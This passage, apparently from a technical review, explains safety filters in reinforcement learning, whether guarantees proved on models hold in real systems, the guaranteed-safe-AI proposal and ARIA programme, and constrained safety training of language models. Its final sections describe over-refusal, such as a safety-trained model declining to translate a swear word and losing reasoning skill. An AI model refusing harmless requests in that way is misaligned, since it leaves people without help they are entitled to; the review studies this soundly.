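The first three proposals have the same reward and lead to the same next state, so an agent that currently holds its speed learns nothing from braking slightly more or less. If it explores by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², only about 0.7% of its proposals exceed 2.44 m/s² and let it learn that braking harder is better.

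Markgraf and colleagues call this effect action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When an agent has several controls, it loses the learning signal in only some directions. For example, if it proposes braking and steering but only the braking is unsafe, it can still learn to steer better. At a corner of the safe set, where two limits apply at once, it may get no signal in any direction.

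Aliasing does no harm when the best safe action is the one the filter substitutes. If the passengers were in a hurry and wanted as little braking as possible, any unsafe proposal would lead to the best result. But the agent would then rely on the filter for that result.

### Filtering the environment or the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare training with the safety filter as part of the environment and as the last layer of the policy. When the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm receives only the consequences of the actions it proposes. When it is part of the policy, the algorithm also has a formula for how changing a proposed action would change the executed one.

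The best achievable return is the same whether a policy chooses only safe actions or proposes any action and has a filter replace unsafe ones with the nearest safe action. This holds under mild assumptions, such as a convex set of safe actions, which ensures that there is only one nearest safe action. The proof uses the fact that the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so any safe policy earns the same return behind the filter. Conversely, for any policy behind the filter, a safe policy can choose the filtered actions directly and earn the same return.

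Training can still differ between the two arrangements. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the return. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements produce identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which use a stochastic policy and a critic that rates only states. The updates differ for algorithms such as TD3, which train a deterministic policy by following the slope of a critic that rates actions.

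With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would be flat across all proposals that lead to the same executed action, so the policy would have no slope to follow. A real critic has errors, which may tilt the flat region enough for the policy to escape. With the filter in the policy, the slope is a product:

effect of proposal on return = effect of executed action on return × effect of proposal on executed action

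For the car, the last factor is exactly zero whenever the proposed braking is below 2.44, whatever the critic predicts.

The usual remedy is to penalise corrections. In the last column of the car's table, the reward is reduced by the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions, and it now rises steadily towards the best action. In principle this penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because an agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action it wants executed. But if the agent acts partly at random, some of its proposals near the edge of the safe set will be unsafe, so the penalty pushes it inwards even if the best action is at the edge.

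Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering to a goal around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. When the filter was part of the policy, they tried two penalties, one based on the current correction and one that also included predicted future corrections.

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Environment, with penalty | Policy, with penalty |
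|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

*Average return with TD3, where values nearer zero are better. The penalty columns show the best of the settings tried. From Markgraf and colleagues.*

Without a penalty, placing the filter in the policy was clearly worse than the other arrangement on three tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. With the better penalty, it performed as well or better, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. Returns varied widely between runs, so the small differences in the table mean little.

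Penalties did not reliably help when the filter was in the environment. All four penalty weights lowered TD3's average return on the pendulum and the building. In the building, a weight of 1 cut corrections per episode from 17 to zero but also lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1, so an agent that never triggers its filter can still perform worse at its task.

A2C was even more sensitive. On the pendulum, a weight of 0.5 improved its return from −177 to −25, while a weight of 2 improved it only to −156. In the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, every weight made A2C worse. At the largest weight, its return fell from −19 to −56, and the filter intervened more often than before.

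### Three kinds of filter on the same tasks

Krasowski and colleagues kept the same verified safe set and varied how the filter handled unsafe actions. They used a pendulum and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, added random disturbances, and trained five standard algorithms ten times each. No filtered agent broke a safety limit, while the unfiltered agents still did after their training had converged.

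On the quadrotor task, which was harder, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one earned more reward on average than substituting the nearest safe action (projection) or letting the agent choose only among safe actions (masking). Replacement also intervened much less often.

This result is surprising because projection changes the agent's action as little as possible. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step. For example, if the car brakes at 2.44 m/s² because the filter allows nothing gentler, it arrives exactly at the edge. From then on, only full braking is safe, so making the smallest correction now can require a much larger one later.

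Subtracting a constant penalty for each intervention gave the highest reward with both replacement and projection, and raised the average above that of the unfiltered agents. Training the agent as if it had proposed the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because replacement actions are often ones the agent would almost never have chosen.

Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a balance point well inside the safe set, so actions that earn high reward are mostly safe too. The navigation results of Markgraf and colleagues suggest that the advice to penalise interventions doesn't apply to tasks where the best path runs along the edge of the safe set.

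### Policies that depend on their filter

An engineer may want to train with a filter and then remove it to save computation. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the safety guarantee applies to the filtered action, so the policy alone isn't guaranteed to be safe. Without the filter, the policy may also lose its ability to do the task.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to find out how often this happens. Run time assurance is the aerospace term for this kind of safety filter. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions without breaking speed limits. The next table shows results for PPO, a standard algorithm, with a filter that checks each action by simulating a backup controller.

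| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

*From Hamilton and colleagues.*

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the safety filter. Even with identical training settings, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out.

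The success rate can also fail to show that an agent depends on its filter. With a different filter, which uses a formula for the safe set, agents trained without a penalty for interventions docked on 85% of attempts in the 2D task with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke a safety limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode, while agents trained with the penalty broke one on about 1 step in 565.

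Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a filter and penalising violations, unless training itself has to be safe. They ranked the methods by how well the agents performed with no filter, so their recommendation suits engineers who plan to remove it. For engineers who will keep the filter, the return with the filter on is the relevant measure.

### The quadrotor study

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured both. They trained agents to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, in a figure of eight, and used a predictive filter to keep its position, speed and tilt within limits. The highest possible return was 250. Some agents trained without the filter, and some of these were penalized for violations. Others trained with the filter, started every episode in a state that the filter could keep safe, and were penalized in proportion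 to the squared size of each correction.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 100 | 202 | 202 |

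*Simulated flights, from Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues.*

The first row supports the critics of filtering, since adding a filter to a finished policy cut its return by 10%. Such a policy hasn't learned to account for the filter. It repeatedly chooses actions that would cross a limit, and the filter overrides them, which causes jerky flight that engineers call chattering. Training with the filter and a penalty of 1 more than halved the rate at which the motor commands changed, and recovered 14 of the 22 points of lost return.

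The same training made the policy useless without its filter, with a return of 31. A penalty of 10 removed this dependence on average and lowered the return by only 3 points, well within the variation between flights. Even with the penalty, the drone violated its limits when it flew unfiltered, so the researchers advise keeping the filter on.

Training with the filter also took fewer steps. The fastest filtered agent reached 80% of its final return in about a seventh of the steps the fastest unfiltered agent needed, although each step took roughly five times as long to compute. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar benefit on pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor tasks in which agents try to control a system with as few updates as possible. Agents trained without the filter and its penalty had to update their controls 1.3 to 1.8 times as often as agents trained with both.

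Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real Crazyflie using policies trained in simulation. The highest possible return was 375. With the filter on, policies trained with neither the filter nor a penalty earned 264, those trained with a violation penalty of 1 earned 312, and the best of those trained with the filter earned 316. Training with the filter raised the return by 20% over training with neither, but by only 1.5% over training with a well-chosen penalty.

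The researchers suggest that the 20% gain was larger than in simulation because the filter was more conservative on the real drone. The filter's model made prediction errors of up to 0.127, six times the largest error in simulation. Planning for errors of that size would have restricted the drone severely, so the researchers used a bound of 0.052, the mean error plus three standard deviations. The smaller bound gave the drone more freedom, but a few observed errors exceeded it.

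### Why the no-loss theorem still holds

None of these results contradicts the theorem of Oh and colleagues, because each breaks one of its conditions or concerns something it doesn't cover. The theorem requires a perfect filter, and one that assumes half the true braking power is imperfect because it blocks safe actions. The theorem also requires the agent to train and operate with the same filter. The drone that lost 10% of its return had trained without one, and the drone that scored 31 had its filter removed after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise calls it critical to use the same filter in both phases, because the policy then learns to avoid needless corrections.

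Aliasing is compatible with the theorem for a different reason. It makes the best achievable return harder to find but doesn't change it. Q-learning with a table eventually tries every action in every state, so it would learn that braking at 4.5 m/s² is best even if many gentler proposals produce the same result. TD3 follows local slopes, so it may stop improving in the flat region where those proposals lie, and it has no convergence guarantee for the theorem to preserve.

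The comparison with unfiltered agents also includes the constraint loss, which the theorem excludes. In the simulated quadrotor task, the figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so no safe policy could follow it exactly. Part of the difference between 222 and 214 would therefore remain even with a perfect filter.

The same uncertainty affects the most ambitious recent test, *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which trained a neural network to act as the safety filter for a simulated humanoid robot. The robot has 29 joints, far too many for the filter to be calculated exactly. While walking and avoiding a protected region, it reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of its unfiltered return. *FAITH* restates the no-loss theorem for its setting but notes that the theorem doesn't cover the learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one. Some of the missing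 3% may be unavoidable if the robot is to keep clear of the region, and the rest may come from an overcautious filter or incomplete learning. Separating these causes would require the return of the best safe policy, which nobody can yet calculate for a robot with this many joints.

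## Whether a guarantee proved on a model holds in the real system

Engineers prove that a safety filter works by using a model of the machine and its surroundings. In the car's model, the brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², so the filter may let the car get as close as 10 m to the wall at 10 m/s. On ice, the brakes might slow it at only 1 m/s². The car would then need 50 m to stop, and it would hit the wall at about 8.9 m/s even though the proof contains no mistake.

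Release tests have a similar weakness, because test conditions may differ from those in which people use the policy. The dispute therefore concerns both hard constraints proved on a model and probability limits established by testing. In this section, performance means the agent's return on the real system, compared with the return it could achieve if its engineers knew that system exactly.

### Conformance

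A proof carries over to the real system if the model covers everything relevant to safety that the real system can do. Engineers call this property conformance, which *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines with reachable sets. A system's reachable set at a given time contains every output, such as a position, that it could produce by then. The model conforms if its reachable set contains the real system's at every time step, for every starting state and sequence of commands in question. This condition is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to transfer.

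Suppose the car brakes fully for one second from 10 m/s, and the model allows any deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s². The model's reachable set is every distance from 7.5 to 8 m. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that a program verifies safety by checking that such sets never overlap an unsafe region. If worn brakes let the real car travel 8.25 m, the model doesn't conform to that car and the proof no longer applies to it.

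Krasowski and colleagues allow a conformant model to be much simpler than the real system, provided that it covers both random variation and what the engineers don't know about the system.

Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real machine, so engineers compare the model with measurements. A measurement outside the model's range disproves conformance, but conformance can't be proved this way, however many measurements fall inside the range. If 3,000 braking tests all stay within it, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 stops in similar conditions fall outside it. A hard guarantee on a model fitted to data therefore depends partly on statistical evidence.

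Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a formula for the effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and an episode of 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of one in a million, and establishing an ε that small would take about 3 million test steps without a mismatch. The formula is pessimistic because it counts every mismatch as a failure, even harmless ones such as weak brakes on an empty road.

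*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) cites recent results showing that conformant models of a system's parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, so engineers can model each part separately.

### The price of a wider model

To account for ice, an engineer can widen the model to include braking as weak as 1 m/s². The guarantee then holds on ice, but the car must start braking 50 m from the wall even on dry roads. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoided such a restriction on their real quadrotor by planning for prediction errors smaller than the largest they had observed, so their model didn't cover all the errors they had measured.

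With more data, a model can allow for a narrower range of behavior and remain credible. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a shield built only from logs of past episodes, with a certificate that bounds the risk under any controller. One experiment used a small grid where 16% of moves slip. Without a shield, the worst controller was almost certain to reach an unsafe square within 16 steps. For one fixed shield, the certified risk was 0.189 when calculated from 3,000 logged episodes and 0.023 when calculated from 120,000. In a separate check with 100 sets of logs at each size, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. The grid behaved the same way during logging and use, so the experiment doesn't show whether the certificate holds when conditions change.

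Policies trained in simulation face the same problem, because a simulator is also a model. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains policies in many randomly varied versions of the simulator and builds uncertainty about the simulator's errors into the safety constraint. The paper proves a guarantee for the transfer to reality and reports safe behaviour with strong performance on two real robots.

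*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports both safety and performance for a wheeled robot trained with a limit on conditional value at risk, the average cost of its worst episodes. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in 500 laboratory trials, while the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. Sensor noise and delays reduced performance but not safety, as one would want from a cautious policy. However, the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the trials didn't test unfamiliar surroundings.

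Good behaviour on a real machine doesn't confirm the theorem behind a method. Mestres and colleagues transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, and the drone flew between waypoints without colliding. They acknowledge a gap between their theory and this implementation, which used biased estimates of how each update would change the return.

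### Legal safety

Other drivers are especially hard to model. A model that allowed them to do anything physically possible would conform, but it would also allow an oncoming car to swerve across the line at any moment. Hardly any state on a two-way road would then count as safe, so the filter would keep the car parked.

Engineers therefore often prove legal safety, which does not cover unavoidable harm caused by others. In driving, this usually means that the car causes no collision as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. Passive safety, a similar requirement for mobile robots, means only that the robot is standing still if a collision happens.

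The rules assumed for other drivers affect performance. Suppose the car needs 4 seconds to turn across an oncoming lane with a speed limit of 50 km/h. If every driver obeys the limit, the nearest oncoming car must be at least 56 m away. Allowing for drivers at 70 km/h raises this distance to 78 m, and allowing for 100 km/h raises it to 111 m. A higher assumed speed covers more real drivers but makes the car wait longer for a gap.

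Legal safety is probably weaker than what a passenger means by "safe". Someone hit by a driver who ran a red light is injured whoever was at fault, and the death rate that RAND used as a benchmark for self-driving cars counts deaths regardless of blame. A legally safe car could even collide more often than a human driver, for example if it braked so abruptly that other cars often hit it from behind. The guarantee is useful for deciding liability, and a stronger hard guarantee may be unattainable in mixed traffic, but the injury rate still has to be measured to find out how often people get hurt.

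### When the trials don't resemble use

A release test of a self-driving car requires no model of other drivers, because real drivers take part in the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. An engineer can conclude that its failure rate is probably low, but only while the surroundings stay the same. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold.

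Suppose a new policy for the delivery robot is allowed to cause at most one collision per 1,000 trips. It causes one collision per 10,000 trips on dry pavements and one per 50 on icy ones. The team tests it on 10,000 trips during a mild year, when 1% of trips meet ice. The robot has three collisions, about what the team should expect, and the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is just under 0.8 per 1,000 trips, so the policy passes.

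| Share of trips on ice | Collisions per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|
| 1%, as in the test | 0.3 |
| 4.5% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 6.1 |

In a hard winter with ice on 30% of trips, the robot collides six times as often as the certified limit allows. The calculation was correct for the test conditions, and a million more trips in those conditions would only have confirmed the rate of 0.3. A separate test on ice would have exposed the problem, but the testers would have had to anticipate ice.

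The team could make the robot wait at the depot whenever it detects ice. The policy would then meet the limit in any weather, but it would earn nothing on 30% of winter trips. The car has a similar tradeoff, since it drives more slowly when its guarantee is based on a wider model.

Another remedy is to check the model's assumptions while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a self-driving car monitor whether it is still in the conditions its model covers, and switch to a backup system if it isn't. The monitor has to detect a problem early enough for the backup system to respond. A car that first detects ice when it brakes 10 m from a wall can no longer avoid a crash, but one that measures the road temperature can slow down earlier.

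### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, and want to extend proofs far beyond cars and drones. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what its designers don't know. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The car's filter is a small example, with equations of motion as the world model, "never touch the wall" as the specification, and the check on stopping distance as the verifier.

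The researchers rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect comes near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The researchers doubt that anyone can write an accurate and readable model of human behaviour. They suggest listing things people might do and verifying safety for all of them, as in the example of the turning car, where the possibilities include speeding drivers.

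They cite civil engineering as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Critics reply that a bridge engineer's calculations give estimates, and that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, where accidents happen. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check the design of a computer that guided the landing. The verification could rule out design errors, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing.

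Guarantees are even harder to prove in biology. Making a DNA synthesiser provably refuse a fixed list of pathogens takes little more than the list, but making it provably refuse every harmful sequence requires a way to predict what a new sequence does in a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such demands to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes formally verified software but thinks building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

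Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and give three replies:

1. The world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee.
2. An AI system capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.
3. Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

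The first reply works only if somebody can estimate the uncertainty, because the guarantee in the formula above is only as reliable as the value used for ε. The second is weaker, because a system can predict the world well without containing a model that anyone can verify. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, since errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or execution. The third is correct, but stating an assumption, such as that the roads are free of ice, doesn't make it true.

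The critics' case is strongest against exact prediction, which the proposal doesn't always require. A conservative model can be safe without being accurate, but it may forbid almost everything, as a synthesiser would if it rejected every sequence whose effects nobody fully understands. The proposal therefore depends on finding a model that is simple enough to verify, broad enough to cover the real system's behaviour, and permissive enough to allow useful work. Such a model exists for a car approaching a wall, but nobody has shown that one exists for new biological sequences.

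Progress since 2024 has been limited to small systems and partial components. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes neural networks that certify safety over a whole region of states, but the method reaches only five dimensions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites learned models with measurable error as evidence that the approach is feasible, and proposes a combined system as future work.

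### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also led an attempt to put the proposal into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings behind a "gatekeeper" that provides mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

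ARIA has since changed course twice. It first cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised machine learning because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, although the existing projects continue to their scheduled end. According to the programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser.

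In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the changes in the revised plan of May 2026: AI advanced faster than expected, and an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers became less likely. Neither reason implies that the physical world is impossible to model, and the plan still lists power grids and medical devices as later targets. But the programme, due to finish at the end of 2027, has dropped the funding round that would have extended the gatekeeper further into physical systems.

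Software is a better place to start because code is itself a formal object. The proof still needs assumptions about the hardware and about what an attacker can do, but it doesn't need a model of weather or pedestrians. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Better AI may make such proofs much easier to produce, but engineers would still have to show that a model of a physical system conforms to the real system.

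One of the original application projects has measured safety and performance together. SAGEflex, at Oxford, aims to coordinate batteries, heat pumps and other devices on the power grid, where operators have not adopted multi-agent reinforcement learning because it lacks safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists the GradMAP method among the project's outputs. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained 1,000 simulated agents, each controlling one device in one home. The training used adjustable penalties, like those in Lagrangian methods, and the network's power flow equations.

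The voltage had to stay within 5% of its nominal value. On one test day, agents trained without this constraint exceeded the limit by up to 3.62% of nominal voltage. Training with the constraint cut the largest violation to 0.95% and raised the day's total cost by about 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724. Over 31 test days, GradMAP had among the smallest violations of the methods compared and cost about 12% less than a rule that left the batteries idle and ran the generators at full power.

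The agents were much safer, with a modest loss of task performance, but some violations remained and the result includes no proof. Part of the 6% loss probably comes from the constraint itself, so no method could avoid it. The agents were also tested on the same kind of power-flow model they were trained on, so the test doesn't show how they would perform on a grid that the model describes badly.

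## The same dispute in training language models

A language model is also a policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the choice of the next token as the action, and the finished response as an episode. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model often has more than 50,000 to choose from. Reward stands for helpfulness or for a correct answer to a maths or programming question, and cost stands for harmful output, such as instructions for a crime.

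A program can check the answer to a maths question, but harm is harder to check, so developers train a second model on human judgements of harm or use an existing model as the judge. A robot's bumper detects collisions directly, whereas the judging model's harm score is a prediction that may be wrong. The reliability of a stated safety level therefore depends on how accurately that model measures harm.

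Checking every action is also harder for a language model, because the car's filter relies on equations of motion and there are no such equations for what a reader will do with a paragraph. Most researchers in this area therefore limit the average predicted cost, or measure how often a model gives harmful answers to a list of prompts. They usually compare the model's performance with its performance before safety training.

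A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb is less helpful to the person who asked. This is a constraint loss, which no method can avoid. But the constraint doesn't apply to algebra, so a model could in principle refuse every harmful request and still answer maths questions as well as before. If its maths score falls, the cause must be either a conservatism loss, because the model now refuses harmless questions, or a learning loss, because training has damaged its other abilities. Researchers disagree about whether safety training can avoid these two losses.

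### Safe RLHF

The first method to apply a cost budget to a language model was Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safe RLHF*. Ordinary RLHF asks people which of two responses they prefer overall. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so annotators have to decide for themselves how to weigh the two. Dai and colleagues separated the questions:

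1. Annotators label a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the first ranking, and a cost model learns from the second ranking and the safety labels.
4. The language model trains to maximise average reward, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost within its limit.

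The cost model turns rankings into numbers with the formula

P(people judge A more harmful than B) = 1/(1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B)))

so a difference in cost of 2 means that people would judge A more harmful 88% of the time. The safety labels fix the zero point between safe and harmful responses.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the requirement as a hard constraint, C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average of C instead. They added an adjustable constant to make the limit stricter or looser.

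They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers. From the second round onwards, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Both human judges and GPT-4 rated the final model as much more helpful than the original. Alpaca-7B had plenty of room to improve in both safety and helpfulness, so this result doesn't show how much performance a model that is already good at its task would lose by being made safer.

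Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier defines the same objective, so the multiplier's advantage must come either from how it changes during training or from the researchers not having tried a better fixed weight.

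The experiment also shows how rough the measure of harm is. Two annotators agreed on safety about 67% of the time, compared with 62% for a single overall preference. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 86% of responses correctly as safe or harmful. Because it was wrong about one response in seven, its classifications alone can't confirm that only one in forty is harmful, which is why the human labels matter.

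### What later constrained methods changed

Chittepu and colleagues object that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and their method adds a release test. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors to Safe RLHF. SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning stage with supervised learning, which is simpler to run. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which should make it harder for many harmless responses to offset a few very harmful ones. The paper's own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

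*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text. Its multiplier follows the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ × excess cost

where α is a step size. Because the rule changes the logarithm, the price of harm can become very small but never zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty.

These changes affect how training uses the cost signal, but they don't correct a wrong signal. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. In the Lagrangian method, an imaginary opponent chooses how heavily to weight cost. Liu, Wu and colleagues let the opponent choose the whole measure of success from a set of plausible alternatives, and train the policy to do well on the worst one. They prove that constrained reinforcement learning is a special case if some policy meets every limit with a margin.

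Their algorithm converges to a policy that no small change can improve to first order. The designer still has to state in advance how far the measure might be from the truth. If the cost model and all the alternatives miss a type of harm, the policy has no protection against it.

### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the best-known evidence that safety training makes models less capable in *Safety Tax*. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two versions of the data: SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before it refuses, and DirectRefusal, in which its reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!"

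They measured reasoning with competition maths problems (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They measured harm with 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails collection and an automatic judge.

| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
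| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

*Results for s1.1-32B, from Huang and colleagues.*

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and much more harmful. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it cut the average reasoning score by 31 percentage points, to below that of the original model. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. The AIME24 scores are the least reliable because the test has only 30 problems, and SafeChain's loss there was three problems.

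Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point, but reduced its rate of harmful answers only from 51% to 42%. LIMO-32B's score fell 8 points with SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because LIMO became no safer, its loss of reasoning ability can't simply be the result of a tradeoff with safety.

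The training data are a more likely explanation. They contained only harmful questions and refusals, with no ordinary questions to keep other skills in use. A model trained for five passes over a thousand examples, all with the same one-sentence chain of thought, may learn to stop reasoning about anything. Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems "unavoidable" when safety training follows reasoning training, but they tested only supervised learning on these two datasets. They acknowledge that the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

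There is some evidence that RLHF can reduce a language model's task performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Lin and colleagues found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, but a slight loss remained.

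The survey defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer to the question in dispute. *SAVeR²* (2026) has a more useful definition:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

If the score stays level or rises, the tax is zero.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several later methods that try to reduce the safety tax by changing the data or protecting part of the network. RealSafe-R1 takes its safety examples from an existing reasoning model, and RPSA freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Another study in the review found that shorter chains of thought in the safety data gave a better trade-off. However, DirectRefusal had the shortest chains and the largest performance loss, so chain length alone can't explain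 the loss.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also lose performance by refusing questions that it could safely answer, much like the delivery robot that waits at the depot. Researchers call this over-refusal. Refusals and reasoning errors can lower a benchmark score by the same amount. On MATH500, s1.1-32B fell from 91.6% to 87.4% after SafeChain training. Its score would have fallen just as far if it had reasoned as well as before but refused 4.6% of the questions.

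Huang and colleagues didn't test whether their models refuse harmless requests, but one of their examples suggests that this happens. They asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The automatic judge classified the original reasoning model's answer as hate speech and offensive language, and the model trained on DirectRefusal declined to answer. The researchers count this as an improvement in safety, but a language teacher would probably call it over-refusal. The measured rates of harm therefore depend on a judgement about which questions deserve an answer, and a model can lower its rate by refusing questions like this one.

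### Keeping safety updates away from other abilities

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* that training can avoid most of the tax. Their method, NSPO, restricts safety updates to changes that have almost no effect on how the network processes ordinary text.

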